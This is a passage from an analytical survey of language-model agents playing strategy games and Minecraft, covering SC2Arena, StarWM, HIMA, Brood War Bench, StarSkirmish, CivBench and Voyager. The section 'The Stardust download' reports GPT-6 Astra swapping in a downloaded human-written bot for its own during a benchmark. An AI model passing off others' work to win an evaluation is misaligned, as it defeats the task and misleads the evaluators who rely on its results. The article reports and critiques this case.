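Later researchers got a small model to win with detailed commands by adding checks around it. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test environment and an agent. The environment, SC2Arena, supports all three races and lets agents play each other. An order names the units and the target, and the text the model receives includes positions. Code lists each unit next to its nearest neighbour and merges the mining workers into one entry.

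Scripts in the interface still send workers to the nearest resources and make units attack automatically, starting with the enemy that has the least health. The model decides where an army goes, but it doesn't need to direct every shot.

StarEvolve, the agent, divides each decision into four steps:

1. A planner, which is a call to the language model, writes commands in plain English, such as "Build a Barracks".
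2. A second call checks the commands against a list of rules written by people. Code adds some of the rules only when they apply, such as an instruction to build a pylon at once when supply runs low. If a command breaks a rule, the planner tries again.
3. An executor, another call to the model, turns the approved commands into exact orders with unit numbers and coordinates.
4. An ordinary Python program checks the form of the orders, the available resources and whether the targets exist. If it finds an error, the executor tries again.

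Each check can run up to three times per decision. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the planner, a large open model called DeepSeek-V3, has 175 minerals and room for three more supply. One rule tells it to build a pylon when fewer than seven supply are left, but the model calls this "not urgent yet" and orders a stalker and a zealot for a total of 225 minerals. The checking call catches both the missing pylon and the overspending, although it puts the cost at 275 by adding the stalker's 50 gas to the minerals. The executor then orders a pylon and a zealot for 200 minerals, reasoning that the game will accept a slightly negative balance, but the Python program rejects the orders.

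An ablation with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, shows how much these steps matter. Each version played 60 games against level 7, 20 with each race against an opponent of the same race:

| Version of StarEvolve | Wins in 60 games | Orders that the game could carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and checks | 33 | 48% |
| Checks only | 24 | 51% |
| Planner only | 22 | 19% |
| Neither | 1 | 21% |

The version with neither step won only one game. Both steps work by calling the model more often, so the model does contribute. But the checks also bring in people's knowledge through the rules and exact arithmetic through the Python program. Shen and colleagues removed the two checks together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's checking from that of the program's. They also reported a significant loss when they stopped ordering and merging units in the text, but the win rate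 fell from 55% to about 47%, or five games in 60, which could easily be chance.

Training raised the score further. Shen and colleagues collected 72 winning games and rated every action $a_t$ by what followed over the next 20 steps, or about 30 seconds:

$$\text{score}(a_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} 0.95^{k} \sum_{m} \big(V_m(o_{t+k}) - V_m(o_t)\big)$$

Here $V_m(o)$ is the value of a measure $m$, such as the size of the army or the number of mining workers, in the observation $o$. Actions followed by growth in these measures score highly, and the factor 0.95 gives earlier gains more weight. After training on the high-scoring actions, Qwen2.5 7B won 73% of its games at level 7, up from 55%. When trained on the winning games without this selection, it won only 42%. The gain therefore came from the training data, particularly from selecting it with a formula based on people's view of good play. Shen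 and colleagues call the process self-improvement, but they also describe distilling data from DeepSeek, which suggests that the small model learned at least partly from a larger one.

StarEvolve's results are hard to compare with TextStarCraft II's for two reasons. Shen and colleagues call levels 6 and 7 "Harder" and "VeryHard", while TextStarCraft II uses those names for levels 5 and 6. They compare results by name, which understates StarEvolve's lead. But they used a small, flat map, where an early attack arrives quickly. The trained agent's wins took about seven minutes on average, so they test long-range planning less than a 20-minute game does. The agent also won about as often at level 7 as at level 6.

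The games between agents are less informative. Every agent started at an Elo rating of 1000, and the trained agent reached 1211 as Terran, 1096 as Zerg and 1080 as Protoss. A 211-point lead predicts winning about 77% of games, while an 80-point lead predicts 61%. In these calculations one win over an equal opponent adds 16 points, so a few lucky games could produce the smaller leads.

### Predicting the next five seconds

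A world model predicts how a situation will change after a given action. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, trained one called StarWM by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on about 50,000 examples. These came from 100 games that a scripted agent played against opponents at levels 6 and 7, with Terran on both sides. Each example consists of an observation, the actions taken, and the observation five seconds later.

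The agent first proposes an action. StarWM then predicts in text what the game will look like five seconds after that action, and the agent reads the forecast and decides again. In one case the agent proposed building a supply depot, which raises the supply limit. The forecast showed minerals falling to 50 with 18 supply still unused, and the agent trained a worker instead.

StarWM predicted the player's own economy well. Its mineral forecasts had an error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.49 for copying the current number. The untrained Qwen3 32B did no better than copying. For the positions of enemy units and buildings, StarWM did slightly worse than assuming that nothing moved. The agent can therefore predict a mineral shortage much better than an enemy attack.

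With Qwen3 32B making the decisions, the agent won more games with the forecasts than without them at all three levels tested: 10 of 20 instead of 4 at level 5, 8 instead of 5 at level 6, and 10 instead of 4 at level 7. In total, it won 28 of 60 games with the forecasts and 13 of 60 without them, a gap that would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The improvement is probably real, but the forecasts may not be the cause, because the agent that uses them also gets a second chance to decide.

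Zhang and colleagues separated the steps only with the smaller Qwen3 8B, in 20 games per version against level 7:

| Version | Wins in 20 games | Time blocked for lack of supply | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 0 | 59% | 25% |
| Second decision, no forecast | 1 | 9% | 78% |
| Second decision, forecast by untrained Qwen3 8B | 2 | 10% | 78% |
| Second decision, forecast by StarWM | 4 | 6% | 82% |

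Most of the improvement in economic management came from asking the model a second time. The trained forecast improved it a little more, and the increase from two wins to four could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues ran the models with written reasoning turned off, so the second call may partly make up for reasoning that the model would otherwise do in one call. In a separate comparison, Chain of Summarization won 2 of 20 games alone and 7 when combined with StarWM. The two methods may complement each other, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

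### Imitating professional players

The strongest results against the built-in AI came from HIMA, an agent that learned from professional players' games. In HIMA, three small language models propose plans and a larger one combines them (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025, *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*). Ahn, Kim and Choi extracted states and actions from recordings of the games and had GPT-4o-mini write a short rationale for each sequence of actions. They then sorted the games into three groups by the armies players built and fine-tuned one 1.5-billion-parameter model on each group. For Protoss, one group relied on carriers and void rays, another on zealots and high templars, and the third on phoenixes and colossi.

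Each specialist proposes what to build over the next three minutes. The planner, GPT-4o-mini, compares the proposals and their rationales with the current situation and writes a single plan. Code carries out the plan, including attacks and scouting. If more than ten enemy units appear, the planner drops the plan and asks for new proposals.

Playing Protoss against Zerg, HIMA won 92% of 50 games at level 5, 82% at level 7 and 16% at level 10, where the built-in AI cheats most. The ablation shows where this strength came from. The first three versions played 20 games at each level and the last played 50:

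| Version | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model, trained on the TextStarCraft II logs | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One 7B model, trained on professional games | 75% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| The same, with the GPT-4o-mini planner | 80% | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Three 1.5B models with the planner | 92% | 84% | 82% | 68% |

Better training data raised the wins at level 5 from 5 in 20 to 15 in 20, a difference that chance would produce only about once in several hundred experiments. Adding the planner to a single model brought one or two more wins per 20 games, which could easily be chance. Ahn and colleagues left enemy units out of the specialists' training data, so only the planner gets any information about the enemy. A single specialist that imitates professional build orders, with no information about the opponent, could already win three games in four at level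 5.

The largest gain in win rate came from replacing one model with three, but the gain also depended on how the games were sorted. When Ahn and colleagues sorted them by opening moves, three specialists with the same planner won no games at level 7. Sorting by speed of development gave a win rate of 40%, and sorting by army gave 82%. Two specialists won 20% of games at level 7, the same as one.

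What each specialist copied therefore mattered a lot. Sorting what they copied into three groups by army may have isolated an especially strong army, such as the carrier fleet that had also helped GPT-3.5 at level 6. Letting each specialist play alone would test this. Ahn and colleagues instead credit the variety of proposals, because the groupings that produced more varied proposals also won more often.

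Results for the other races suggest that HIMA depends heavily on its code. At level 5, it won 92% of games as Protoss against Zerg, but 50% as Zerg against Zerg and 4% as Terran against Terran. Ahn and colleagues attribute the poor Terran results to the race needing finer unit control than their scripts provide. The planner is the same for all three races and the professional games cover them all, so the scripts are a likely cause, although the specialists may also differ in quality.

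HIMA won all ten games against each of three earlier agents: SwarmBrain, TextStarCraft II and the agent with the carrier prompt. HIMA learned from professional games, so these wins don't show that its language models reason better.

### Learning from its own games

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios*, gave the model written lessons instead of fine-tuning it. Their agent, SEMA, uses Qwen3-Next 80B. After each game, one call to the model uses a database of tactics to write a review of the agent's mistakes and successes in fewer than 200 words, and code adds the review to a store of experience. During later games, another component retrieves these lessons and the action taken in the most similar earlier moment, and a third call makes the decision.

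Code also shortens the text that the model receives. It treats each item in the observation, such as the mineral count or the state of a unit, as a point in a network. The link between two items $i$ and $j$ depends on how much both changed since the last observation:

$$w_{ij} \propto |\Delta_i \Delta_j| \,\ln\!\big(1 + |\Delta_i \Delta_j|\big)$$

The code drops items whose removal hardly affects the structure of the network. According to its developers, this cuts the model's input by about 70% and the time per decision by more than half. But an item that hasn't changed has $\Delta = 0$ and no links, so it is among the first the code drops, a problem the developers don't discuss. An enemy building that has stood unchanged for a minute may show a player exactly which attack to expect, but this rule gives it no weight.

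In full games against the two easiest levels, with Protoss against Terran, SEMA won 94% to 100%, a single language model 69% to 75%, and a rule-based program 53% to 63%. In three small battles between groups of marines, which are basic Terran soldiers, SEMA won 68% to 88%, but the rule-based program won more often than the single model, 46% to 55% compared with 32% to 40%. As in LLM-PySC2, a model on its own was more useful for running an economy than for directing soldiers.

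The stored lessons seem to account for much of SEMA's advantage. Without the component that writes them, the win rate fell from 100% to 72% at level 2 on one map, and from 88% to 47% in the smallest battle. The language model wrote the lessons, so this gain owes more to the model than the gains from replayed games or professional recordings do. However, the database of tactics also feeds into the reviews, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the model's.

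The opponents were very weak, and the baselines did worse than in earlier work. In tests by Ahn and colleagues, HIMA won 94% of its games at level 4 when playing Protoss against Terran, but in SEMA's tests it won 85% to 100% at the easier levels 1 and 2. The new setup may be harder, or the copy of HIMA may be weaker than the original. The number of games is also uncertain. SEMA's developers report 50 games per map, which can only give even percentages, yet many of their win rates are odd numbers such as 53%, 75% and 95%.

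## Playing in real time and writing a program that plays

In most of the StarCraft II experiments above, the game paused while the model reasoned. In live matches of Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the original StarCraft, the game keeps running. While the agent reasons, its workers keep mining, but it spends none of the money, and its soldiers fight without new orders. By the time it replies, the situation may have changed.

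An agent that takes $t$ seconds per decision makes $60/t$ decisions a minute. Doubling the thinking time halves the number of decisions, so longer thinking helps only if the gain from better decisions exceeds the loss from making fewer. The agent can partly offset that loss by putting several orders into one reply, but then it commits to the later orders before it knows how the earlier ones went.

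A model can avoid the trade-off by writing a program before the game and letting the program play, or by playing a game in which the players take turns. These are different tasks, and thinking uses up something different in each:

| Task | When the model thinks | What picks the moves during the game | What extra thinking uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing live | While the game runs | The model | Seconds of the game |
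| Writing a program that plays | Before the game | The program | Time for testing before the deadline |
| Playing in turns | Between moves, while the game waits | The model | Money and space in the context window |

### Live matches between agents

Ben Swerdlow built a version of Brood War that people could play only through agents. Friends with little StarCraft experience did surprisingly well, because they told their agent to attack and it built a small army and attacked. To see how far the agents could get on their own, Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, had them play 171 live matches against each other. Each agent was a model in a coding harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, at a fixed level of reasoning effort. The best systems played 18 games each, which fits a tournament where 19 systems each met once. These are the top eight:

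| System | Wins in 18 games | Actions a minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Astra, extra-high effort | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Codex Astra, medium effort | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Codex Astra, low effort | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, medium effort | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, low effort | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
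| Codex 5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |

The winner, Astra, made about 12 actions a minute, while human players make 30 to 300. Swerdlow concludes that no model played beyond a beginner's level, and that a beginner who built defensive cannons inside the enemy's base would have won every game. This is one observer's judgement, because the tournament had no human or scripted opponent for comparison. For the same reason, Astra's 18 wins in 18 games show only that it was better than the other agents.

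The older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. In the clearest case, xAI's Grok 4.6 produced 11,138 tokens of reasoning in one game but sent only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a combat unit. Slow play also left agents with fewer workers and more unspent minerals. Five minutes into a game, Grok agents averaged seven workers and 537 unspent minerals, while Astra agents averaged 15 workers and 241 unspent minerals.

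Newer models sometimes made the same mistake, which Swerdlow suggests may explain why some lower-effort settings did better. In the table, only Sol did better at lower effort, and the difference of one or two games is well within chance. Astra did better the longer it thought, but a gap as large as the one between 18 and 14 wins would turn up about one time in ten even if effort made no difference. A strong model may gain more from a better decision than it loses by waiting five seconds, at least against opponents that are also slow.

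The best tactic in the tournament worked because of that slowness. Codex agents often sent a single Probe, the Protoss worker, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. The opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime. Human players also harass early, so the Codex agents may have copied a familiar opening rather than worked out that their opponents were slow.

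The agents showed less evidence of planning over several minutes. Codex agents delayed their technology and sent one or two basic units at a time into defended bases. They often split the economy, army production and army control among subagents that hardly communicated. The subagent controlling the army sent each new soldier straight into battle, unaware that the others meant to build a larger force. When Swerdlow helped direct the subagents, Codex planned its attacks much better, so poor coordination was probably part of the problem. Claude Fable more often built an economy and climbed the tech tree. It won one game after getting as far as Mutalisks, which are flying Zerg units, but in another Claude Opus 5 overran it before Fable's factory had produced an army.

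### The same models with and without a clock

The systems in Brood War Bench differ in their harness as well as in speed. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates speed better by running one war game, STAR, in two modes. Two models command identical armies on a 15-by-15 hexagonal grid with varied terrain and fog of war. In the turn-based mode they can think as long as they like, while in the real-time mode the battle continues as they think.

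Some models came in two versions, a "Thinking" version, which reasons at length in writing, and an "Instruct" version, which answers more directly:

| Model | Win rate, turn-based | Win rate, real-time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 23% | 73% |

Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first of 14 models in turn-based play and second to last of 18 in real time. Only nine models appear in both rankings, so the models faced different opponents in each. The order within each pair is a fairer comparison, and it reversed in both pairs. Several turn-based win rates are multiples of one thirteenth, as they would be after a single match against each of 13 opponents, so small differences between those rates mean little.

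The rankings themselves use an Elo rating with a twist. After each match the change in rating is multiplied by

$$M = 1 + \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{surviving}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + \beta\left(1 - \min\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{game}}}{T_{\text{max}}},\,1\right)\right)$$

so a quick win with few losses counts for more. Because this rewards speed directly, the plain win rates are easier to interpret.

The number of actions explains much of the reversal. Qwen3 30B Instruct took 492 actions per game, while the Thinking version took 95. More of the Instruct version's commands failed (31%, compared with 19% for the Thinking version), but it still acted far more often. Speed also depends on the computers that run a model. Li and colleagues credit some of GLM-4.6's first place in the real-time mode to highly optimized servers. On slower machines, the same model might have placed lower without reasoning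 any worse.

They describe the result as a "strategy-execution gap" and infer that planning and carrying out a plan are distinct abilities in these models. However, a model that plans and executes equally well but takes five times as long would show the same reversal. To separate the explanations, researchers could slow the game down by the ratio of the models' thinking times and see whether the Thinking versions recover their lead.

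### One hour to write a bot

In TextStarCraft II, the model gave orders, and scripts written by people carried them out. StarSkirmish, a benchmark by Kai McPheeters, leaves both jobs to the model, which has one hour to write a C++ program that plays Brood War as Protoss. After that, the model can't intervene, and the program makes every decision, from the order of buildings to the movement of individual soldiers.

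The model starts with a skeleton program that only mines. It also gets the source code of three simple demo bots, a library that simulates fights and one that analyses maps. It can compile its program, play practice games against other bots and read reports on those games. The opponents come in tiers, from the demo bots up to Stardust, which many consider one of the best human-written bots. All games are Protoss against Protoss, on three maps.

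McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, reports the first round of results, from September. Ten models wrote five bots each, and these 50 bots, nine human-written ones and the demo bots all played each other six times, for about 11,300 games. From these games McPheeters fitted Elo ratings, in which a bot rated $R$ beats one rated $R_i$ with probability

$$P(R, R_i) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_i - R)/400}}$$

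The score averages this probability over the 12 bots not written by a model, then rescales it so that the weakest demo bot gets 0 and Stardust gets 100. A score of 50 therefore puts a model halfway between those two bots on this scale and doesn't mean that it wins half its games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) describes the October round, which was scored by plain win rate. Five bots from each of nine models played 13 fixed opponents, ten of them human-written, 18 times each. GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 37 to 39%. A model that beat the three demo bots every time would get 23% from those games alone, so a total of 38% would mean it won about a fifth of its games against human-written bots. Claude Opus 5.5's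 drop from shared first place is hard to interpret because the harness, the reasoning effort and the scoring all changed between rounds.

Against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, GPT-6 Astra's bots won 7% of their games, or about 19 of 270. The comparison is lopsided because the models had an hour and the humans could spend years. But McPheeters notes that real bot tournaments are significantly harder than playing on these three small maps.

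The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early, while their own bots still lost. That looks like planning, because the model accepts early losses to get information it can use later. But the pattern comes from nine models, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37% while practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Programming skill could also explain the pattern, since a model that programs well has a working bot sooner and more time left to test it. Randomly assigning models a fixed number of practice games would show whether the practice itself raises scores.

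The practice opponents are also the opponents in the final test. A model can spend an hour tuning its bot against Stardust, and the bot then plays Stardust in the tournament, so the score measures preparation for known rivals rather than new ones. A few human-written bots that no model could practise against would serve as a held-out test.

Programming skill seems to account for much of the score. In both rounds, the ranking was similar to those on olympiad programming problems in C++ and on a test of unusual machine-learning code. In October, its rank correlation with a broad index of model intelligence was only 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Luck also matters. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 percentage points apart, about twice the spread for GPT-6 Astra.

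### The Stardust download

On 2 October 2026, between the two rounds, viewers watched GPT-6 Astra compete on StarSkirmish against Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. Kotzer (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that Astra, which was struggling, downloaded Stardust, a bot Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and used it in place of its own. McPheeters rolled back Astra's code to remove Stardust and let the model continue.

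Kicevski (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* that the task was to build a bot. Importing a finished one defeated that purpose, because any wins would have measured Nielsen's programming. The StarCraft II agents raise the same problem of credit, although researchers supplied the human expertise for those agents, whereas Astra fetched it. Neither account quotes Astra's instructions, so it isn't clear whether they explicitly ruled out downloads. A viewer described the model as "frustrated", but the published evidence shows only what it did.

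According to Kotzer, McPheeters said a few hours later that Astra could now beat top-tier bots. But two days after the match, in posts quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000 and later added, "The answer was no." The October benchmark ran without internet access, so its 7% is the more reliable measure of Astra's own work.

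### Revising a program between matches

A program written before the game can't learn from its opponent unless the model revises it. LLM Skirmish (2026), an earlier benchmark in which scripts fight small real-time battles, tests such revision. In a five-round tournament, five models each write a script, the scripts play each other, and the models see the results before they write the next version. The published results cover 250 matches.

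Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 matches and GPT 5.2 won 68. To measure improvement, the organizers had all 125 scripts play each other in 7,750 simulated matches, so scripts from every round faced the same opponents. From the first round to the last, the average win rate rose by 20 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 16 for GLM 4.7, 7 for GPT 5.2 and 6 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Gemini 3 Pro's scripts got worse over the rounds instead of better. Its first-round scripts won 70% of their matches, more than any other model's, and its later scripts won 15%. The first scripts were short and followed a simple plan of making cheap fighters and rushing the enemy base. In later rounds the model loaded far more of the old match results into its context than the others did, and the organizers suspect that this hurt its performance. They add that the shared harness may instead have been a poor fit for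 Gemini.

The four improvements don't prove that the models learned about their opponents, because there was no control group of models that revised their scripts without seeing any results. Those models might also have written better scripts, just as the second decision alone accounted for most of the economic improvement in the StarWM experiment. More code didn't always help. One of GPT 5.2's last-round scripts had 39 helper functions and ranked in the bottom tenth.

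### Taking turns in Civilization VI

Looking and thinking still take up resources when a game doesn't run in real time. In Civilization VI, a turn-based strategy game, players found cities, develop technologies and compete for one of six kinds of victory in games that can last 300 turns or more. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connects language models to the game through 76 tools. The model gets only the information it requests, and each request takes up time and context. It can't see a hostile soldier next to a city until it requests a list of units, whereas TextStarCraft II includes all visible enemy units in every inventory.

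Liam Wilkinson, who built the interface, calls the resulting blindness the "sensorium effect". In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Wilkinson (2026) describes a game in which the agent led its rivals in trade, had alliances on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory, but had not noticed French culture spreading across the map for about a hundred turns. When it did notice, every peaceful countermeasure failed. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed the French city of Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

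Nuclear weapons require a long chain of research and production, so the agent could evidently carry out a plan with many steps. It failed at an earlier step, noticing which rival threatened to win and how. In another of Wilkinson's games, the agent played India under Gandhi, a leader suited to religion, and built a strong science programme while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

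CivBench measures how common such lapses are. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 won three of 23 full games, all through science and on the easier of two maps. The models were too evenly matched, and the games too few, for a ranking. Every agent received a playbook of more than 200 lines with an instruction to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to victory, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent didn't check during those last 20 turns.

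Checking might not have saved them, since in the other 12 defeats the agent did check and still lost. The agents also did not ignore the whole playbook. It advised having four or five cities by turn 100, and Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 4.0 and 4.7. They may find it easier to act on advice about what to build than on advice to look for trouble that hasn't yet appeared. But without comparison games that left out the playbook, it is unclear how much of their expansion came from the advice.

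The researchers also tested whether the agents did what they said they would. The playbook asks for a diary with concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. From a sample of these entries, another language model extracted 142 commitments and judged whether the agent carried them out within ten turns. If $Y$ is the number carried out and $P$ the number carried out in part, the score is

$$\frac{Y + 0.5\,P}{\text{all commitments}}$$

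Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, GPT-5.4 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66%. A human independently labelled 100 of the commitments, and the two judges agreed on 92. Allowing 20 turns instead of 10 raised the overall score only from 58% to 63%, so lateness alone doesn't explain the agents' failures.

A low score may reflect good planning if the agent dropped a commitment because circumstances had changed. An agent that cancels a new city because an enemy army has arrived gets the same score as one that forgot to build it. But one of the commitments the agents failed to carry out was "Check victory progress", and it's hard to think of a change in the game that would make that unnecessary.

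## Planning aids built for Minecraft agents

The agents in Civilization VI seldom checked how close their rivals were to winning. Minecraft agents have no rival to watch, but they have to carry out a long, well-documented chain of steps. Since 2023, researchers have added parts to the harness that do some of this work, and how much planning the model still does varies widely between agents.

### A diamond pickaxe from bare hands

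A player who starts with nothing can make a diamond pickaxe in 13 steps:

| Step | Uses up | Requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chop wood | – | Bare hands | 3 logs |
| 2. Craft planks | 3 logs | – | 12 planks |
| 3. Craft a crafting table | 4 planks | – | 1 crafting table |
| 4. Craft sticks | 4 planks | – | 8 sticks |
| 5. Craft a wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Crafting table | 1 wooden pickaxe |
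| 6. Mine stone and coal | – | Wooden pickaxe | 11 cobblestone, 1 coal |
| 7. Craft a stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | Crafting table | 1 stone pickaxe |
| 8. Craft a furnace | 8 cobblestone | Crafting table | 1 furnace |
| 9. Mine iron ore | – | Stone pickaxe | 3 iron ore |
| 10. Smelt the ore | 3 iron ore, 1 coal | Furnace | 3 iron ingots |
| 11. Craft an iron pickaxe | 3 ingots, 2 sticks | Crafting table | 1 iron pickaxe |
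| 12. Mine diamonds | – | Iron pickaxe | 3 diamonds |
| 13. Craft a diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | Crafting table | 1 diamond pickaxe |

Listing what each step requires and uses up means looking up recipes, which a language model can often do from memory.

The quantities are a matter of arithmetic. Let $n_v$ be the number of an item $v$ that the whole plan needs, $y_v$ the number that one round of crafting makes, and $q_{uv}$ the number of an ingredient $u$ that one round uses up. The player needs $c_v$ rounds of crafting, which determine the amount of each ingredient:

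$$c_v = \left\lceil \frac{n_v}{y_v} \right\rceil, \qquad n_u = \sum_v q_{uv}\, c_v$$

The four pickaxes need eight sticks. Each craft turns two planks into four sticks, so the player crafts twice and uses four planks. The crafting table takes another four planks and the wooden pickaxe takes three, for a total of 11, and three logs give 12. A planner that calculated the sticks separately for each pickaxe would round up four times, get a total of 15 planks and chop a fourth log.

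The order also follows from the recipes, because every item has to come after the things it needs. A program can find this order by starting from the goal and working backwards. It needs a safeguard against loops, since iron ingots make a block of iron and the block can be turned back into ingots, as *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (2025) points out. With that safeguard, ordinary code can produce the whole table from a list of recipes.

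The recipe table doesn't help the player find the iron. The player may start in a desert without trees, dig into lava, get lost in a cave or die. Small choices also matter, since a player who leaves the crafting table on the surface needs another log to make a new one underground. Handling these problems takes perception, movement and changes of plan, which recipes alone don't provide.

### Repairing a plan and following a recipe tree

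DEPS (describe, explain, plan and select) is an early agent from 2023. Its language model writes a plan as a short program in which each line mines or crafts something. A separate controller tries to carry out the plan by turning short instructions into movements in the game. The model then receives a description of what succeeded and failed, explains the failure and writes a new plan. When several steps could be done in any order, a selector picks the one with the shortest predicted time.

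The prompt in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (DEPS, 2023) includes an example of a plan being repaired. The first plan for a stone sword is to collect wood, make planks and sticks, and then mine cobblestone without a tool, which yields nothing in Minecraft. The example then gives a revised plan, so it shows the model both what a plan looks like and how a missing tool can spoil it. Later copies of DEPS gave the model more help. In the version that *BAR* (2025) uses for comparison, the prompt also contains the item's recipe, so the model doesn't have to remember it.

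In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the recipe tree into the harness. For each goal, code retrieves the relevant text from the Minecraft Wiki and the recipe list, and GPT-3.5 uses it to fill in a form listing the item, the quantity, the materials, the tool and a short note. Every material and tool becomes a new goal with its own form, until nothing is missing. Code then works through the tree from the bottom up.

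For each goal in the tree, the model picks from about nine structured actions, such as "explore", "dig down" and "craft". Scripts written by the researchers carry out these actions, using exact data on nearby blocks. If an action fails, the model receives the reason and can try again, up to 30 times per goal. After a success, the harness stores the list of actions, and the model later condenses several of these lists into one reference plan.

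Zhu and colleagues added these parts one at a time and played 40 games of ten minutes with each version. The table gives the share of games in which the agent reached each milestone:

| Version | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four aids | 57.5% | 32.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| With the goal tree | 90% | 90% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
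| Feedback added | 97.5% | 95% | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| Wiki text and recipes added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Memory added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

Each of the last two additions brought a gain in diamonds that would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The wiki text includes advice on where to find diamonds, so part of its effect comes from better information. All five versions use a language model and the same scripts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model itself contributes. The researchers could have measured this by having code follow the recipe tree and call the scripts without a model.

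Ghost in the Minecraft reports a 67.5% success rate at getting diamonds, compared with 20% for VPT, a network that learned from online videos, and 0.6% for DEPS. VPT had to recognize everything from the screen and press the keys itself, whereas Ghost in the Minecraft used scripts that had data on the surrounding blocks. Its higher success rate therefore can't show that language models plan better than networks like VPT.

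### Voyager's library of programs

In Voyager, the model chooses its own goals and writes the code that pursues them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe a loop built around GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next task from the agent's inventory, surroundings and earlier successes and failures. The prompt asks for varied discoveries and for tasks that aren't too hard yet. This part is the automatic curriculum.
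2. Code searches the skill library, a store of programs from earlier tasks, for the five whose descriptions fit best.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, which can call the stored ones.
4. The program runs in the game and returns messages, such as a note that seven more iron ingots are missing, and any programming errors.
5. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded and suggests a correction if it didn't. This is self-verification.
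6. A successful program goes into the library. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

Wang and colleagues give GPT-4 ready-made functions for crafting, smelting, fighting and exploring. Another function, `mineBlock`, finds and collects a given block within 32 blocks of the player. With these functions, step 6 of the pickaxe plan takes two lines of code. The functions are built on Mineflayer, the library that the Gemini team also used.

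Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. The ablations show how much it lost after single changes. The last column applies the published ratios to the 63 items:

| Change | Reported effect | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of tasks | 93% fewer items | 4 |
| No self-verification | 73% fewer items | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many | 11 |
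| No skill library | Progress levels off later in the run | – |

Replacing GPT-4 gives the best evidence of the model's contribution, because the rest of the harness stayed the same. This comparison mainly measures programming ability, which also seemed to account for much of the score when models wrote bots for StarSkirmish.

The random order is a weak baseline for GPT-4's curriculum, since it can assign a diamond tool to an agent that has no wood. Wang and colleagues also wrote a curriculum by hand, which did worse than GPT-4's. They attribute this to the handwritten curriculum ignoring the agent's current situation. A stronger test would compare GPT-4's curriculum with a program that reads the inventory and proposes whatever the recipe tree allows next. GPT-4's curriculum sometimes included a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game at the time.

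GPT-4 also does the self-verification, but code could do much of it. The prompt forbids tasks such as placing torches, whose success would not show in the player's status. Most remaining tasks end with a new item in the inventory, which a program can check exactly. The 73% loss therefore shows that checking is valuable, but not that a language model has to do it.

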